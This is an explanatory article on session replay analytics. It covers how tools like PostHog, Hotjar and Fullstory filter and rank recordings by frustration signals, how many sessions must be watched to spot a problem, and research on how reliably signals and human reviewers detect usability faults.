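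According to PostHog's *Analyzing results*, the link from an experiment to its recordings opens a list that by default includes only people who did what the experiment measures, such as completing a purchase. A product manager who wanted to know why a new checkout sold less would see only customers who had bought something, and would have to change the filters to see those who hadn't.

### Filters, segments and recordings already played

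Hotjar can filter sessions by page, behaviour, device, survey answers, experiment and details the site supplies about its users, such as their industry. A session must match every filter, but the matches can come from different parts of the visit. A search for people who viewed the checkout and rage-clicked will include someone who rage-clicked only on the home page, unless the person searching limits the rage-click filter to the checkout.

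Sentry's customers search for sessions by typing conditions into a search box. Sentry's *Session Replay Properties* lists dozens of properties they can search by, including the text on a button that a visitor clicked. Datadog's customers can filter sessions by user, device, browser, error type and attributes they define themselves, according to Ma and Motgi's *Find, analyze, and collaborate on user sessions in Datadog Session Replay*.

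Fullstory's *Getting Acquainted with OmniSearch* describes the broadest search, which covers almost everything in a session, including typed text. As the viewer adds conditions, Fullstory shows what percentage of all users still match, so the viewer can get an idea of how common a problem is without watching any sessions. But masking limits what anyone can search for. The lamp shop can't find everyone who typed a particular discount code, because the codes never left the visitors' browsers.

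Limits in the search tool can also cause missing results. Splunk's monitoring software used to search only the first 1,000 spans (records of individual operations), and the company acknowledged that this could miss important sessions. It has since removed the limit.

A viewer who expects to ask the same question again can save the filters as a segment. Fullstory added segments in October 2014 and provides some ready-made ones, such as new users this week and people on mobile devices. Colleagues can see one another's segments, and a user can set up an alert for one. New sessions join a segment whenever they match its filters. For a fixed set of examples, PostHog has collections and Datadog has playlists, to which people add recordings one at a time. According to Datadog's *Session Replay Playlists*, adding a replay also extends its storage if the person adding it has permission to do so.

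Most of these tools can also separate recordings that somebody has already played from the rest. Hotjar has a menu with the options "Not played" and "Already played". It initially hid played recordings by default so that customers could focus on new ones, according to its article *Cut through the noise in your recordings with these two new features*. Hotjar's current guide says the list shows all recordings by default. Sentry can search for replays that the viewer hasn't seen, and Datadog keeps a personal watch history.

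Teams need to know whose viewing marks a recording as watched. Fullstory marks watched sessions separately for each user, according to Fullstory's *How do I know if I've already watched a session?*, so two colleagues may unknowingly go through the same recordings. PostHog avoids this duplication by letting a viewer hide recordings that anyone has watched. But half of all views in PostHog's study lasted 17 seconds or less, so the filter may hide a recording from everyone who uses it, even though nobody has seen most of it.

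### A broken form in Clarity

*Watch what matters* (2021) illustrates how a company might search for sessions that explain a problem on its website. Microsoft, Clarity's vendor, wrote it to promote a new feature that breaks down frustration signals by groups of visitors. In the example, a company has launched an email campaign for its new website, and Clarity reports rage clicks in 23.28% of sessions. The new feature shows that 51.1% of all the rage clicks come from Windows users in India who arrived through the campaign. The company opens the recordings for this group and, in one of them, sees visitors struggling to fill in a broken form field. It saves the filters as a segment and monitors it to check that its fix has worked.

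The method is sensible, but 51.1% means little without the group's share of traffic. Suppose the site had 10,000 sessions, so that 2,328 contained rage clicks, and each of those contained the same number of rage clicks. About 1,190 of them would then belong to the campaign group. If the group made up half of all traffic, 24% of its sessions would contain rage clicks, compared with 23% of the others, and knowing that a session came from the campaign would barely help a reviewer find rage clicks. If the group made up a fifth of traffic, the rates would be 60% and 14%, and there would be good reason to open its recordings first.

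One recording can show that a form field fails, but not that it caused most of the rage clicks. To find out, the company could count how many of the segment's rage clicks landed on that field. The share of the segment's sessions with rage clicks is a better test of the fix than the number of rage clicks. Visits from an email campaign usually dwindle after a few days, so the number would fall even if the field stayed broken.

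### How many sessions to watch

The number of recordings worth watching depends on how common the problem is. Let p be its base rate, the share of sessions that contain it. A random session has a chance of 1 − p of not containing the problem, and n random sessions have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being free of it. The chance of seeing the problem at least once therefore has the same form as the chance of recording it:

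chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to a table from MeasuringU, which studies how easy products are to use, a test with 12 people has a 46% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of users and an 11% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. The same chances apply to 12 recordings chosen at random, which is as many as PostHog's median viewer opened in three months.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p, so a good approximation is:

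n = 3/p

| Share of sessions with the problem | Chance of seeing it in 12 recordings | Recordings for a 95% chance | Playing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 14 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 5% | 46% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 11% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | About 3,000 | 250 hours |

The approximation also helps to interpret a search that finds nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, applies it to drug trials with more than 30 patients. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty recordings without a problem therefore suggest that it affects no more than about 5% of sessions. For twelve recordings, the exact formula, which is better for small numbers, gives an upper limit of 22%.

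The guide also includes the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to people watching replays. If a viewer recognises a problem only half the time, p is effectively halved and the number of recordings needed doubles. The recordings must also be selected at random. Sentry's *Replays Page and Filters* says that its list is sorted by time by default, so on a busy site the first 12 recordings may all come from the same few minutes. The 95% applies to each problem separately. If a site has 20 problems that each affect 5% of sessions, someone who watches 59 recordings will miss one of them on average.

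Microsoft's *Rage clicks* reports that some clicks on Bing's search box had no effect, which affected 4% of the people who clicked it. If the rate per session was about the same, someone watching 12 random recordings of people using the box would have had a 39% chance of seeing the fault, and would have needed to watch 74 for a 95% chance. The team instead opened recordings with rage clicks, saw people clicking repeatedly on the box, and fixed the problem by reducing the margins around it.

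### What a good filter does, and what it leaves out

A good filter works by raising p. If it keeps a share a of the sessions with the problem and a share b of all sessions, the new base rate is:

p × a ÷ b

Suppose 500 of the lamp shop's 100,000 sessions contain a discount code that the page accepts but never applies. The base rate is 0.5%, so a viewer choosing at random would need to watch about 600 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Now suppose the viewer filters for people who typed in the discount box and left without buying, and this leaves 900 sessions, 450 of them with the fault. The filter has kept 90% of the affected sessions but only 0.9% of all sessions. The base rate is now 50%, so five recordings are enough.

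In Datadog's landing-page example, seven recordings of people who left would be enough if a single fault caused the whole drop and was visible in the replay. PostHog's suggestion to watch five people who left at the troublesome step is therefore reasonable after a large, sudden drop, but it would be much less reliable after a drop of two or three percentage points.

The filter on the lamp shop's sessions also excludes 50 shoppers who encountered the fault and bought anyway, perhaps without noticing that they had paid full price. They may have the best claim to a refund. Once the viewer understands the fault, a second search for everyone who used the discount box would include these shoppers.

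A bad filter can reduce p to zero. The discount fault is a silent failure, so someone who searched only for sessions with errors might watch 3,000 recordings without seeing it, unless a session with the fault also happened to contain an unrelated error. Someone convinced that delivery costs were driving shoppers away might search for visits to the delivery page and also miss most of the affected shoppers. Fullstory says that, apart from its ready-made segments, nearly every search its customers make is unique. That suggests people ask a wide range of questions, but their searches return only sessions that match what they thought to ask about.

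A team can find problems it didn't suspect by watching some random recordings without a filter, but only if the problems are fairly common. If it watched a dozen recordings a month, it would need five months for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of sessions. For the same chance of seeing a problem that affects one session in a thousand, it would need almost 21 years.

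## Ranking sessions by signs of frustration

Customers who aren't investigating a particular problem still have to choose which recordings to watch. Fullstory's *Using Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, and Dead Clicks*, the post that launched the company's frustration signals, calls "How do I know which sessions to watch?" perhaps the most-asked question in the company's history. Until then, customers had to start with a hypothesis and test it with a search. The update added a ready-made segment called "Rage clicked recently" to the sidebar, so customers could find people who had repeatedly clicked on something without having to guess what it was first. Customers could also search for error clicks and dead clicks, and narrow any of these searches to one page or button.

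Signals like these are most valuable for finding problems that users don't report. Fullstory's *The complete guide to fixing customer frustration online* reports that only 43% of consumers leave feedback after running into a problem. The others may still show their frustration in the session, for example by clicking a broken button four times before they leave.

### The same clicks under different rules

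Vendors disagree about how many clicks make a rage click and how fast they must come. Contentsquare's *2026 Digital Experience Benchmarks* (2026), Hotjar's *Use Cases for Filtering Recordings* and Datadog all give numbers. Microsoft describes Clarity's rule only in words. According to PPC Land, Sentry requires five rapid clicks, and Fullstory treats its exact rule as a trade secret. The invented lamp-shop session is a convenient test of these rules because the shopper clicked "Apply" at 10.2 seconds and three more times between 11.0 and 12.1 seconds.

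| Tool | Rule for a rage click | The lamp-shop shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Contentsquare | At least three clicks on an element in under two seconds | Counts |
| Datadog | More than three clicks on an element within one second | Doesn't count |
| Sentry | Five or more rapid clicks on one element | Doesn't count |
| Hotjar | Five clicks on the same element within half a second | Doesn't count |
| Microsoft Clarity | Repeated clicks in a small area within a brief period | Unclear |
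| Fullstory | Several rapid clicks or taps in the same area | Unclear |

Hotjar's rule is very strict, since a visitor has to click about every eighth of a second to meet it. Another Hotjar help page says six clicks within 600 milliseconds, which is no easier. A strict rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more visitors who are in trouble. A site that ran two of these tools would get different rage-click rates from the same visitors.

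The definitions of a dead click also differ, and this matters even more to the lamp shop. In Fullstory's *Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, Dead Clicks, and Thrashed Cursor*, a click is dead if nothing on the page changes within a few seconds, so the shopper's clicks on "Apply" count. Mouseflow's *Friction Events & Score*, the manual of another replay tool, limits dead clicks to things that look clickable but aren't, and excludes real buttons and links. Mouseflow's dead clicks would therefore help the shop find a picture that looks like a button, but not a button that had stopped working.

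An error click is a click that comes right before a software error. Fullstory includes errors that appear only in the browser's console, so the shopper's first click would probably count. As the launch post notes, the timing doesn't prove that the click caused the error, but it gives a developer a place to start looking for the cause.

Hotjar records a U-turn when a visitor returns directly to the previous page within seven seconds. Microsoft calls this a quick back and Mouseflow calls it a bounce, but neither gives a time limit. Fullstory records a thrashed cursor when the mouse moves erratically or in circles, so that signal is limited to desktop computers. AI agents have rough counterparts to some of these signals, such as repeating a tool call that keeps failing.

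A tool may also detect fewer signals in some kinds of session than in others. Datadog ignores repeated key presses, so it doesn't register somebody pressing Delete over and over. PPC Land reports that as of mid-2026 Datadog's recorder for mobile apps detected error taps but not rage taps or dead taps. A low count from such an app is weak evidence that the app works well.

### Turning signals into a ranking

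There may still be far too many recordings with rage clicks to watch, so several vendors combine the signals into a score. Hotjar bases its frustration score on signs such as U-turns, rage clicks and negative feedback from the visitor during the session. Its relevance score, which is meant to predict how useful a recording will be, draws on session length, the numbers of pages and actions, rage clicks, U-turns, console errors, typing, form use, and events that the site's own code reports. Hotjar doesn't publish the weights. If longer and busier visits score higher, the lamp-shop shopper's 31-second visit would probably rank low for relevance, even though it contains a clear fault.

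Mouseflow does publish its weights. A visitor's session gets:

- five points for each element the visitor rage-clicks, and five for each missing page (a 404 error);
- two points for each error click, and two for each quick return to an earlier page;
- one point for each run of very fast browsing, and one for each element with dead clicks on a given page view.

Suppose the failed discount code counts as a rage click and an error click. The lamp-shop shopper then has seven points. Another shopper who opens four lamps in turn, going quickly back to the list after each, has eight and ranks higher. That shopper may be happy, and Mouseflow gives price comparison as a possible reason for such returns. The shop could correct the order with a custom signal, which lets developers assign points to any event. Ten points for a rejected discount code would put the failed checkout well ahead. But the developers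 would have to know about rejected codes in advance, and a ranking was appealing partly because it didn't require anyone to know what to look for.

Fullstory bases its list of most frustrated sessions on combinations of signals, and opening a recording from the list takes the viewer straight to the troubled moments. Contentsquare gives each session a score from 0 to 100 and ranks problems by their effect on the business. LogRocket uses a severity score that a model has learned.

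The top sessions in a ranked list may all show the same fault. If a broken payment button causes the worst sessions of the week, a manager who watches the top ten may learn about nothing else. The Fullstory guide describes a better routine at the travel company TravelPerk, where staff search for rage clicks, note which part of the app people are clicking, and then search more widely for sessions involving that part. They can then set that fault aside and look for the next one.

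### How common the signals are

Contentsquare's *The true impact of frustration on digital experiences in 2026* (2026) reports some sign of frustration in 35.2% of sessions. The company compared the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 on 6,500 websites, according to Contentsquare's *AI is Rewriting How Consumers Discover Brands* (2026). Pages that took more than three seconds to load affected 10.9% of sessions, down by a fifth from a year earlier. Rage clicks rose by 1.5%.

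Figures for 2023 were somewhat higher. Contentsquare's *Nearly Sixty Percent of Brands See Drop in Online Traffic and Consumption* (2024) found friction in 40% of visits and rage clicks in 5.5%.

Fullstory's *Digital Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), based on 18 billion sessions, reports that rage clicks rose by 77% in a year and dead clicks by 35%, while errors fell by 8%. Fullstory concludes that companies fix errors but neglect other sources of frustration. That may be true of its customers, but a rise of 77% is hard to reconcile with Contentsquare's 1.5%. The two companies have different customers and different rules, and may be counting different units. Longer visits explain little of Fullstory's increase, because the average session grew by 42% but the time people were active in it grew by only 7%. Neither company's figure is a reliable measure of whether the web as a whole is becoming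 more frustrating.

Some published rates also count clicks rather than sessions, so a reviewer can't use them to predict how many sessions will be flagged. Fullstory's *Consumer Mobile Frustration Is Rising* (2025) found 929 dead clicks per 1,000 mobile sessions in data from 2024. It describes mobile users as hitting dead ends "in nearly every visit", but the rate doesn't show that. If the clicks were scattered at random, about 60% of sessions would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because a person who makes one dead click is likely to make several. The Fullstory guide's older average of 308 error clicks per 1,000 sessions has the same limitation.

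Based on Contentsquare's figure, a filter for any sign of frustration would leave 35,200 of 100,000 sessions, or about 2,900 hours of playback at five minutes each. Even if the filter caught every session with a particular fault, the fault would be at most 2.8 times as common in the filtered list as in all sessions (1 divided by 0.352). At the 40% reported for 2023, it would have been 2.5 times as common. The lamp shop's discount fault affects 0.5% of sessions, so a reviewer using the filter would need to watch about 210 recordings, instead of 600, for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is still more than most people will watch in a year.

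The share is so high partly because Contentsquare defines frustration broadly. Its eight signs include clicking a button at least three times, with no time limit, and viewing a page without clicking or tapping. A visitor who presses a plus sign three times to order four lamps would count as frustrated, and so would one who reads an article to the end and leaves.

Long visits also collect more signs than short ones, as Contentsquare warns. If each page has a 5% chance of producing a sign, a three-page visit has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-page visit has a 64% chance. The filter would tend to select the people who stayed longest, many of whom stayed because they liked the site. Contentsquare therefore recommends looking at rates for individual pages, which largely avoids this problem. It also reports that reducing rage clicks per page by 1.5 percentage points adds a page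 view to each session, but this looks like a correlation. A well-made site could have fewer rage clicks and longer visits without one causing the other.

### Whether the visitor is frustrated

Vendors are fairly open about false alarms. In the launch post, Fullstory tells customers that their rage-click sessions may not "seem very ragey", because visitors tend to click "Next" and "Previous" buttons repeatedly. PPC Land also lists image carousels, sliders and quantity boxes. Hotjar's *How to spot and analyze rage clicks to understand customer behavior* says that some people click repeatedly out of habit while they read. A dead click may come from a visitor clicking the background to close a pop-up, and a thrashed cursor may come from a broken mouse.

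Fullstory's customers can mute frustration signals from a particular button, but only for new sessions. They can also limit a search to places where repeated clicking has few explanations other than frustration, such as the button that submits a payment. Fullstory suggests considering repeated clicks elsewhere carefully before dismissing them. If a common task requires dozens of quick clicks on "Next", the page may need a redesign even if nobody is angry.

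These examples show that false alarms happen but not how often. Measuring that requires some independent evidence of how visitors felt, and a recent study with a promising accuracy figure doesn't have it. Joseph (2025), in *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data*, used 443,660 sessions from a fashion shop's website. Joseph labelled a session as frustrated if it met any of five rules:

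- **Rage burst:** at least three events in a row on the same page, no more than two seconds apart.
- **U-turn:** going to a page and back within two seconds, without adding anything to the cart or buying in between.
- **Cart churn:** adding and removing items without buying anything.
- **Search struggle:** clicking at least three search results without adding anything to the cart or buying.
- **Long wandering:** spending over 20 minutes and viewing at least five products without buying.

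The rules labelled 57,736 sessions as frustrated, and 47,710 of them (83%) met the rule for long wandering. In an online fashion shop, that rule fits someone who enjoys looking at clothes at least as well as someone who is struggling.

Joseph then trained several models to predict the labels. The best, a neural network that reads a session's events in order, matched them about 91% of the time, which measures how well it reproduced the five rules. No visitor said whether they were frustrated, and no observer watched them, so the result can't show whether the rules identify frustration correctly. A site could apply the rules directly to a finished session and match the labels every time.

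The 91% also comes from a test in which half of the sessions carried the label. In the data Joseph used for modelling, which left out visits with a single event, 18.9% of sessions carried it. In the balanced test, the network caught 93% of labelled sessions and wrongly flagged 11% of the others, so its precision, the share of flagged sessions that really had the label, was 89%. If 18.9% of sessions were labelled and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 66%. Joseph acknowledges that the study reports no results for the real mix of sessions.

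The model would be more useful if it could predict trouble while a visitor is still on the site, in time to offer help. Given only the first five events, it did no better than guessing, but given the first 20 it was 88% accurate. That accuracy may partly reflect visit length, since a session that reaches 20 events is more likely to become a long, wandering one than a session that ends after six.

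Researchers get more modest results when they ask people how they feel or watch them work. For *The Frustrometer*, Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues (2026) had 14 students use interactive charts to answer questions about films. They recorded the students' mouse and eye movements, heart rate, skin response and faces. One researcher watched the videos and marked when each student seemed to be on track, uncertain or stuck. The students rated their own frustration after each group of tasks.

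Students who spent more time stuck tended to report more frustration, but the link was only moderate, with a median correlation of 0.32 (0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they always rise together). Time spent stuck was more strongly linked to lower confidence, at −0.48, perhaps because students rated their confidence after every task. The best models could distinguish five-second stretches of being stuck from stretches of being on track about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only the mouse did nearly as well as one that used every sensor, which is encouraging for session replay because it records the mouse but none of the other sensors.

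The test left out the uncertain stretches, which made up over 40% of the students' time. When the researchers included them, performance fell sharply. Website visitors also spend plenty of time exploring, and no one can remove that time before the software classifies their behaviour. The researchers also don't know whether the students would have agreed with the labels that marked them as stuck. The 70% is a rough indication at best, because there were so few students, all in their twenties and from one class.

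Larger studies have tested whether mouse movements reveal emotion. In one part of *How is your user feeling?* (Hibbeln, Jenkins and colleagues, 2017), 80 people in Germany and Hong Kong customised a product online and rated their emotions after each step. The speed and distance of their mouse movements accounted for about 17% of the variation in how negative they felt, leaving most of it unexplained.

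Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, found less evidence that mouse use reveals stress. They randomly assigned 994 people, working at home with their own mice, to a stressful or an easy version of an experiment. Participants in the stressful version had to count 287 squares among hundreds of similar shapes, believed they were taking an intelligence test, and reported more stress than the others. Both groups then clicked on circles and dragged shapes around the screen, but neither conventional statistics nor machine learning found a clear, systematic difference in how they used the mouse. The researchers also describe the earlier evidence as mixed, and suspect that some studies with disappointing results were never published.

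This is a reason not to read much into a thrashed cursor. It is a weaker objection to using rage clicks, because the participants' stress came from counting shapes, and the buttons they clicked worked normally. A rage click is usually a response to something the page did or failed to do, and a viewer can check that in the recording without knowing the visitor's mood. In the Fullstory guide, staff at the language site SpanishDict noticed people clicking repeatedly on verb conjugations, and made those clicks bring up pronunciations and meanings. The discovery was useful whether those visitors were annoyed or merely curious, so it is safer to treat a rage click as a sign of a possible fault at that spot than as a sign of an angry customer.

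### What a flag is worth

Vendors don't seem to publish the precision or recall of their signals. Recall is the share of problem sessions that a signal flags. A reviewer would want both measures, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows.

Suppose 2% of a site's sessions contain a serious problem. A signal flags 60% of those sessions, and also raises a false alarm in 4% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 2,000 have the problem, and the signal flags 1,200 of them. It also flags 3,920 of the 98,000 sound sessions. The reviewer gets a list of 5,120, and the precision is:

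1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 3,920) = 23%

A flagged session is nearly 12 times as likely to contain the problem as a random session, which has only a 2% chance, even though more than three-quarters of flagged sessions are false alarms. To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, a viewer would need to watch 12 flagged recordings or 149 random ones. The signal could therefore determine whether someone who watches only a dozen recordings finds the problem.

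The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Change | Sessions flagged | Precision | Problem sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,120 | 23% | 800 of 2,000 |
| False alarms in 1% of sound sessions | 2,180 | 55% | 800 of 2,000 |
| Recall of 90% | 5,720 | 31% | 200 of 2,000 |
| Problem in 0.2% of sessions | 4,112 | 3% | 80 of 200 |

Excluding clicks on a "Next" button from the signal would more than double its precision if that removed three-quarters of the false alarms. Catching more of the real cases would improve precision much less, though it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how many visitors a fault affected. For a problem a tenth as common, the same signal is right about once in 34 flags. That is still nearly 15 times better than choosing recordings at random, but a reviewer might well give up on the signal after watching 20 of them.

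A team can check precision fairly easily by watching 50 flagged recordings and counting how many show a real problem. Recall is much harder to check. In the original example, the 800 missed cases make up only about 0.8% of the 94,880 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to watch around 350 unflagged sessions to be 95% sure of seeing even one.

The cases that frustration signals miss also differ from the ones they catch. The signals detect physical reactions to a problem, so a ranking favours sessions with faults that make people click. A shopper who misreads the delivery charge, decides a lamp is too expensive and closes the tab produces no signal.

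## What people find in recordings, and how far they agree

A ranked list can point someone to a promising recording, but they still have to notice what is wrong. People mostly report finding errors whose effect on visitors was unknown, silent failures, dead ends in the design, slow pages, and the causes of complaints that staff couldn't reproduce. Most of these reports come from software companies, often about faults in their own products.

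### The problems, with cases

An error report shows a developer the broken line of code but not whether the error affected any visitors. The developer at lablab.ai couldn't tell what his error did to the page until a replay showed him the duplicate image. Jiang and Vinegar call his problem a hydration error, which can force the browser to fetch and draw parts of a page again. A visitor might see a badly broken page or almost nothing unusual.

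A large number of errors can even distract from the problem users actually have. PostHog's *Replay Vision watches the session recordings you never will* describes a page where customers check whether they have installed its web analytics properly. The page produced 24,740 errors in 30 days because it requested fresh data every time it loaded and the server refused requests that came too often. According to PostHog, customers weren't running into that problem, but were clicking on a line of plain text about completing the installation, which looked like a button. The real button was next to it, under a different label.

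Silent failures give developers even less to go on. PostHog's *Our session replays are opening their own pull requests* describes a filter menu that closed as soon as it opened, so clicks did nothing. On 1 July, two people at different customers rage-clicked on it within 17 minutes of each other, and one gave up on what they were setting up. Another menu had been ignoring people's first click since 23 June. The search box for choosing events sometimes reported "No results" for an event that existed, because the software had stored a mistaken empty answer and kept showing it for up to a minute. Anyone who tried to reproduce the fault after that would have found the search working. An AI model, not a member of staff, spotted all three faults in the recordings.

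People have found silent failures too. A team at Mixpanel saw a customer using the product without belonging to any project or organisation, which should have been impossible, and used the replays to trace how this had happened. Oxford City Council's *Using user data to improve services* (2017) reports that a review of its online forms found faults the council hadn't known about, particularly for people on mobile phones. The council had no user researchers and no money for regular user testing, so it relied on Hotjar recordings, Google Analytics and feedback tools. The council doesn't describe the faults or say which tool revealed them.

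A website's design can stop a visitor even when the software works as intended. One PostHog user trying to define a group of people searched for a property they shared, got "No results" and gave up. The property was listed under the next tab. A programmer checking the search would have found no bug, because the open tab contained no match.

Of the problems people find in recordings, slow pages have the weakest published evidence. Jiang and Vinegar explain that a developer may know a page's largest element took too long to appear without knowing which element it was, and that a replay can highlight it. They name no customer who fixed a slow page this way. Replay may also be less necessary for this, because timers can measure slowness in every session. A recording can also show what visitors did while they waited, such as clicking again or leaving.

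The most convincing cases for session replay are complaints that staff can't reproduce, because someone has already tried to find the problem without a recording. A Mixpanel customer kept getting an error in a feature called Custom Events, but the support team couldn't reproduce it. A replay showed that the error appeared only after the customer had added tags in a table, and the support engineer could then tell the developers. In *Debugging a User Issue with PostHog and Claude Code*, Naveed, an independent developer who had recorded sessions for months without watching any, describes a sign-up that failed for people who registered through an existing account with another company. This was the shortest way to sign up and the one a developer would least suspect.

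### Successes without a denominator

These accounts show what replay can find, but not how much viewing it takes. Hotjar advertises customers who increased revenue by $120,000, saved more than 50 hours on bugs or earned a 400% return. Amplitude reports that the game publisher Electronic Arts watched replays after noticing fluctuations in how new members joined one of its programmes, and made changes that cut onboarding time by 30%. None of these companies states how many recordings its customers watched or how many hours produced nothing, and vendors have little reason to publicise fruitless viewing.

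Mixpanel comes closest to describing routine viewing. Its designers meet every week to watch randomly chosen recordings, and the company's post mentions one result, a small change to the search field in its replay tool. The meetings may well have led to more, but the post doesn't give the number of meetings held. A team could work out how often its own viewing turns up something useful by noting, each time, how long it spent, how many recordings it opened and what it found. After a few months it would know whether an hour of watching is usually worth the time, which it can't learn from vendors' case studies.

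### Why the visitor did it

Recordings often help explain why software failed, although Sohn and Mooney say that replay shows Datadog's support staff when a fault occurred and that they need the error tracker and server records to learn its cause. A visitor's reasons are harder to find because the visitor doesn't speak. A recording of an abandoned checkout shows the last thing the visitor did before leaving, but not the reason, although Amplitude claims that its customers can see why people leave.

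Oxford City Council learned to be careful about interpreting abandoned forms. Some of the people who abandoned them lived outside Oxford and weren't entitled to the services they had started applying for, so the council counts those cases as successes. Up to 20% of people gave up within seconds, which the council considers normal behaviour that it probably can't change. On its noise-complaint form, 9% of people left when asked for their name and address. This strongly suggests that the question put them off, but it doesn't show why. Some may have feared that a neighbour would find out who had complained, while others may just have wanted a shorter form. Promising confidentiality could reassure people worried about their neighbours, but it wouldn't help those who wanted fewer questions.

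The University of St Andrews had a similar difficulty with Hotjar's heatmaps. *How we are using Hotjar to improve our web pages* (Kindness, 2021) reports that visitors clicked on things that weren't links. Either the design made those things look clickable, or the visitors wanted information that the page didn't contain. The clicks look the same in both cases, but a designer would fix the appearance in the first and add the information in the second.

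Usability researchers often ask people to think aloud as they work, which makes it possible to estimate how much silence hides. Sauro, Atkins and Lewis, in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, compared videos of people looking for a nonstop flight from Denver to Los Angeles on United Airlines' website. Four researchers from MeasuringU found 38 problems in 16 videos of people thinking aloud. In 24 videos of other people doing the same task in silence, they found only 29. The two lists had 21 problems in common, which makes 46 different problems altogether. The silent videos therefore missed 17 of the 46, or 37%, even though there were half as many again to watch. (The article puts the overlap at 31%, but that counts each shared problem twice in the total. The correct figure is 46%.)

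Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the two groups contained different people. But MeasuringU's earlier analysis of 153 videos also found 36% to 50% more problems when people spoke. People don't seem to need to say much for this to happen. In another set of videos, they talked only about a third of the time. Half of their remarks just described what they were doing, and about a quarter explained a decision.

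Someone watching a website's recordings knows less about each visitor's goal than the researchers who watched the silent videos, who knew that every participant wanted a nonstop flight to Los Angeles. A visitor who opens a lamp's page and leaves after 40 seconds may have rejected the lamp, or may already own it and have come back to check which bulb it takes. If the reason matters, the site's owners have to ask visitors, for example with a one-question survey that appears when someone leaves the page.

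### From one sighting to a count

A recording can show that a problem exists, but a company deciding whether to fix it also needs to know how many people it affects. The way to find out is to describe the sighting in terms of recorded events and search for other sessions that match. Suppose a viewer has just watched the lamp-shop shopper fail to apply a discount code, and the shop logs the events of every session. The count might go as follows:

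1. The viewer writes the sighting as a query: a click on "Apply", then a failed network request within one second, and no completed order in the session.
2. The query returns 340 sessions from the past month.
3. The viewer opens 20 of them at random. In 17, the shopper had the same trouble, and in the other three an unrelated request happened to fail. About 85% of the matches are real, or 289 sessions.
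4. Shoppers clicked "Apply" in 4,000 sessions that month, so the fault stopped about 7% of the attempts to use a code.

Viewers can easily skip the third step, but without it they are only counting sessions that match a query. The final step matters because a discount box fault that affected 289 sessions would be serious, even if those sessions were a tiny share of a large shop's traffic.

PostHog did something similar with the property hidden under the next tab. From one recording, it couldn't tell whether the person had made an unusual mistake. Its usage data showed that thousands of people had reached the same dead end, including 673 who had searched for "email" under the wrong tab. The company raised the priority of the fix and released it the same afternoon. PostHog reports only the two people in the recordings for the menu that closed itself, so it's unknown how common that problem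 was.

An intermittent fault needs a more careful query. The event stream might show that a search returned nothing, but that is often the correct result. To count PostHog's mistaken empty results, an analyst could look for people who searched for an event name, got "No results", and then found an event with exactly that name a few minutes later. This would miss everyone who gave up after one try, so the count would be a minimum.

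Some problems, such as a shopper misreading the delivery charge, don't produce an event that the shop can search for. The shop can still estimate how common the mistake is by having someone watch a random sample of recordings and count the cases. If six of 100 shoppers who reached the delivery page appeared to misread the charge, the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 13%. That range accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, and another viewer of the same recordings might have counted three such shoppers, or twelve.

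### How far reviewers agree

Nearly three decades of research has found that reviewers disagree a good deal. Most of it uses recordings of usability tests, in which people attempt a set task. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators listed 93 different problems between them, but only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

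The evaluators agreed more about serious problems, but not enough to make one person's list reliable. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), another paper on the same experiment, reports that 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. Each evaluator also chose the ten worst problems from the full set of 93. No problem was on all four lists, and 11 were on at least two. Four of those 11 had been missed by at least half of the evaluators when they watched the tapes, so people can overlook a problem and still consider it severe once somebody points it out.

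Hertzum and Jacobsen's review *The evaluator effect* (2003) found the same pattern in eleven studies, among both beginners and experienced evaluators. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Researchers usually calculate this by dividing the number of problems both people found by the number that at least one of them found. In one pair, for example, one person found 14 problems and the other found 17, with ten in common. Together they found 21 different problems (14 + 17 − 10), so their agreement was 48% (10 ÷ 21). This percentage can sound worse than it is, since the person with the longer list found ten of the other's 14 problems.

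The lowest figures also come from studies in which evaluators used different methods, set different tasks or watched different participants. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 results with a median agreement of 27%, many of them from such studies. Where all the evaluators watched the same participants, the median was 59%.

That 59% now looks too high. *Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, added two results that Sauro's review had left out and reported that average agreement fell from 59% to 48%. That comparison seems to set a median against a mean. From the figures in Sauro's table, the mean fell from about 52% to 48%, and the median fell from 59% to 42%. On either measure, two people who watch the same recordings should expect to share a little under half of what they find.

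For *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) recruited 19 experienced professionals, split into two groups, to watch people price a house move on the website of U-Haul, a truck rental company. The average professional reported about a third of the problems that their group found. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the professionals had been evaluating usability for 17 years on average, according to *If I mentioned the 'observer effect' in usability testing*, an article by Userfocus, a company that trains usability professionals. The professionals also disagreed about how serious the problems were. Of the problems that several people in a group reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

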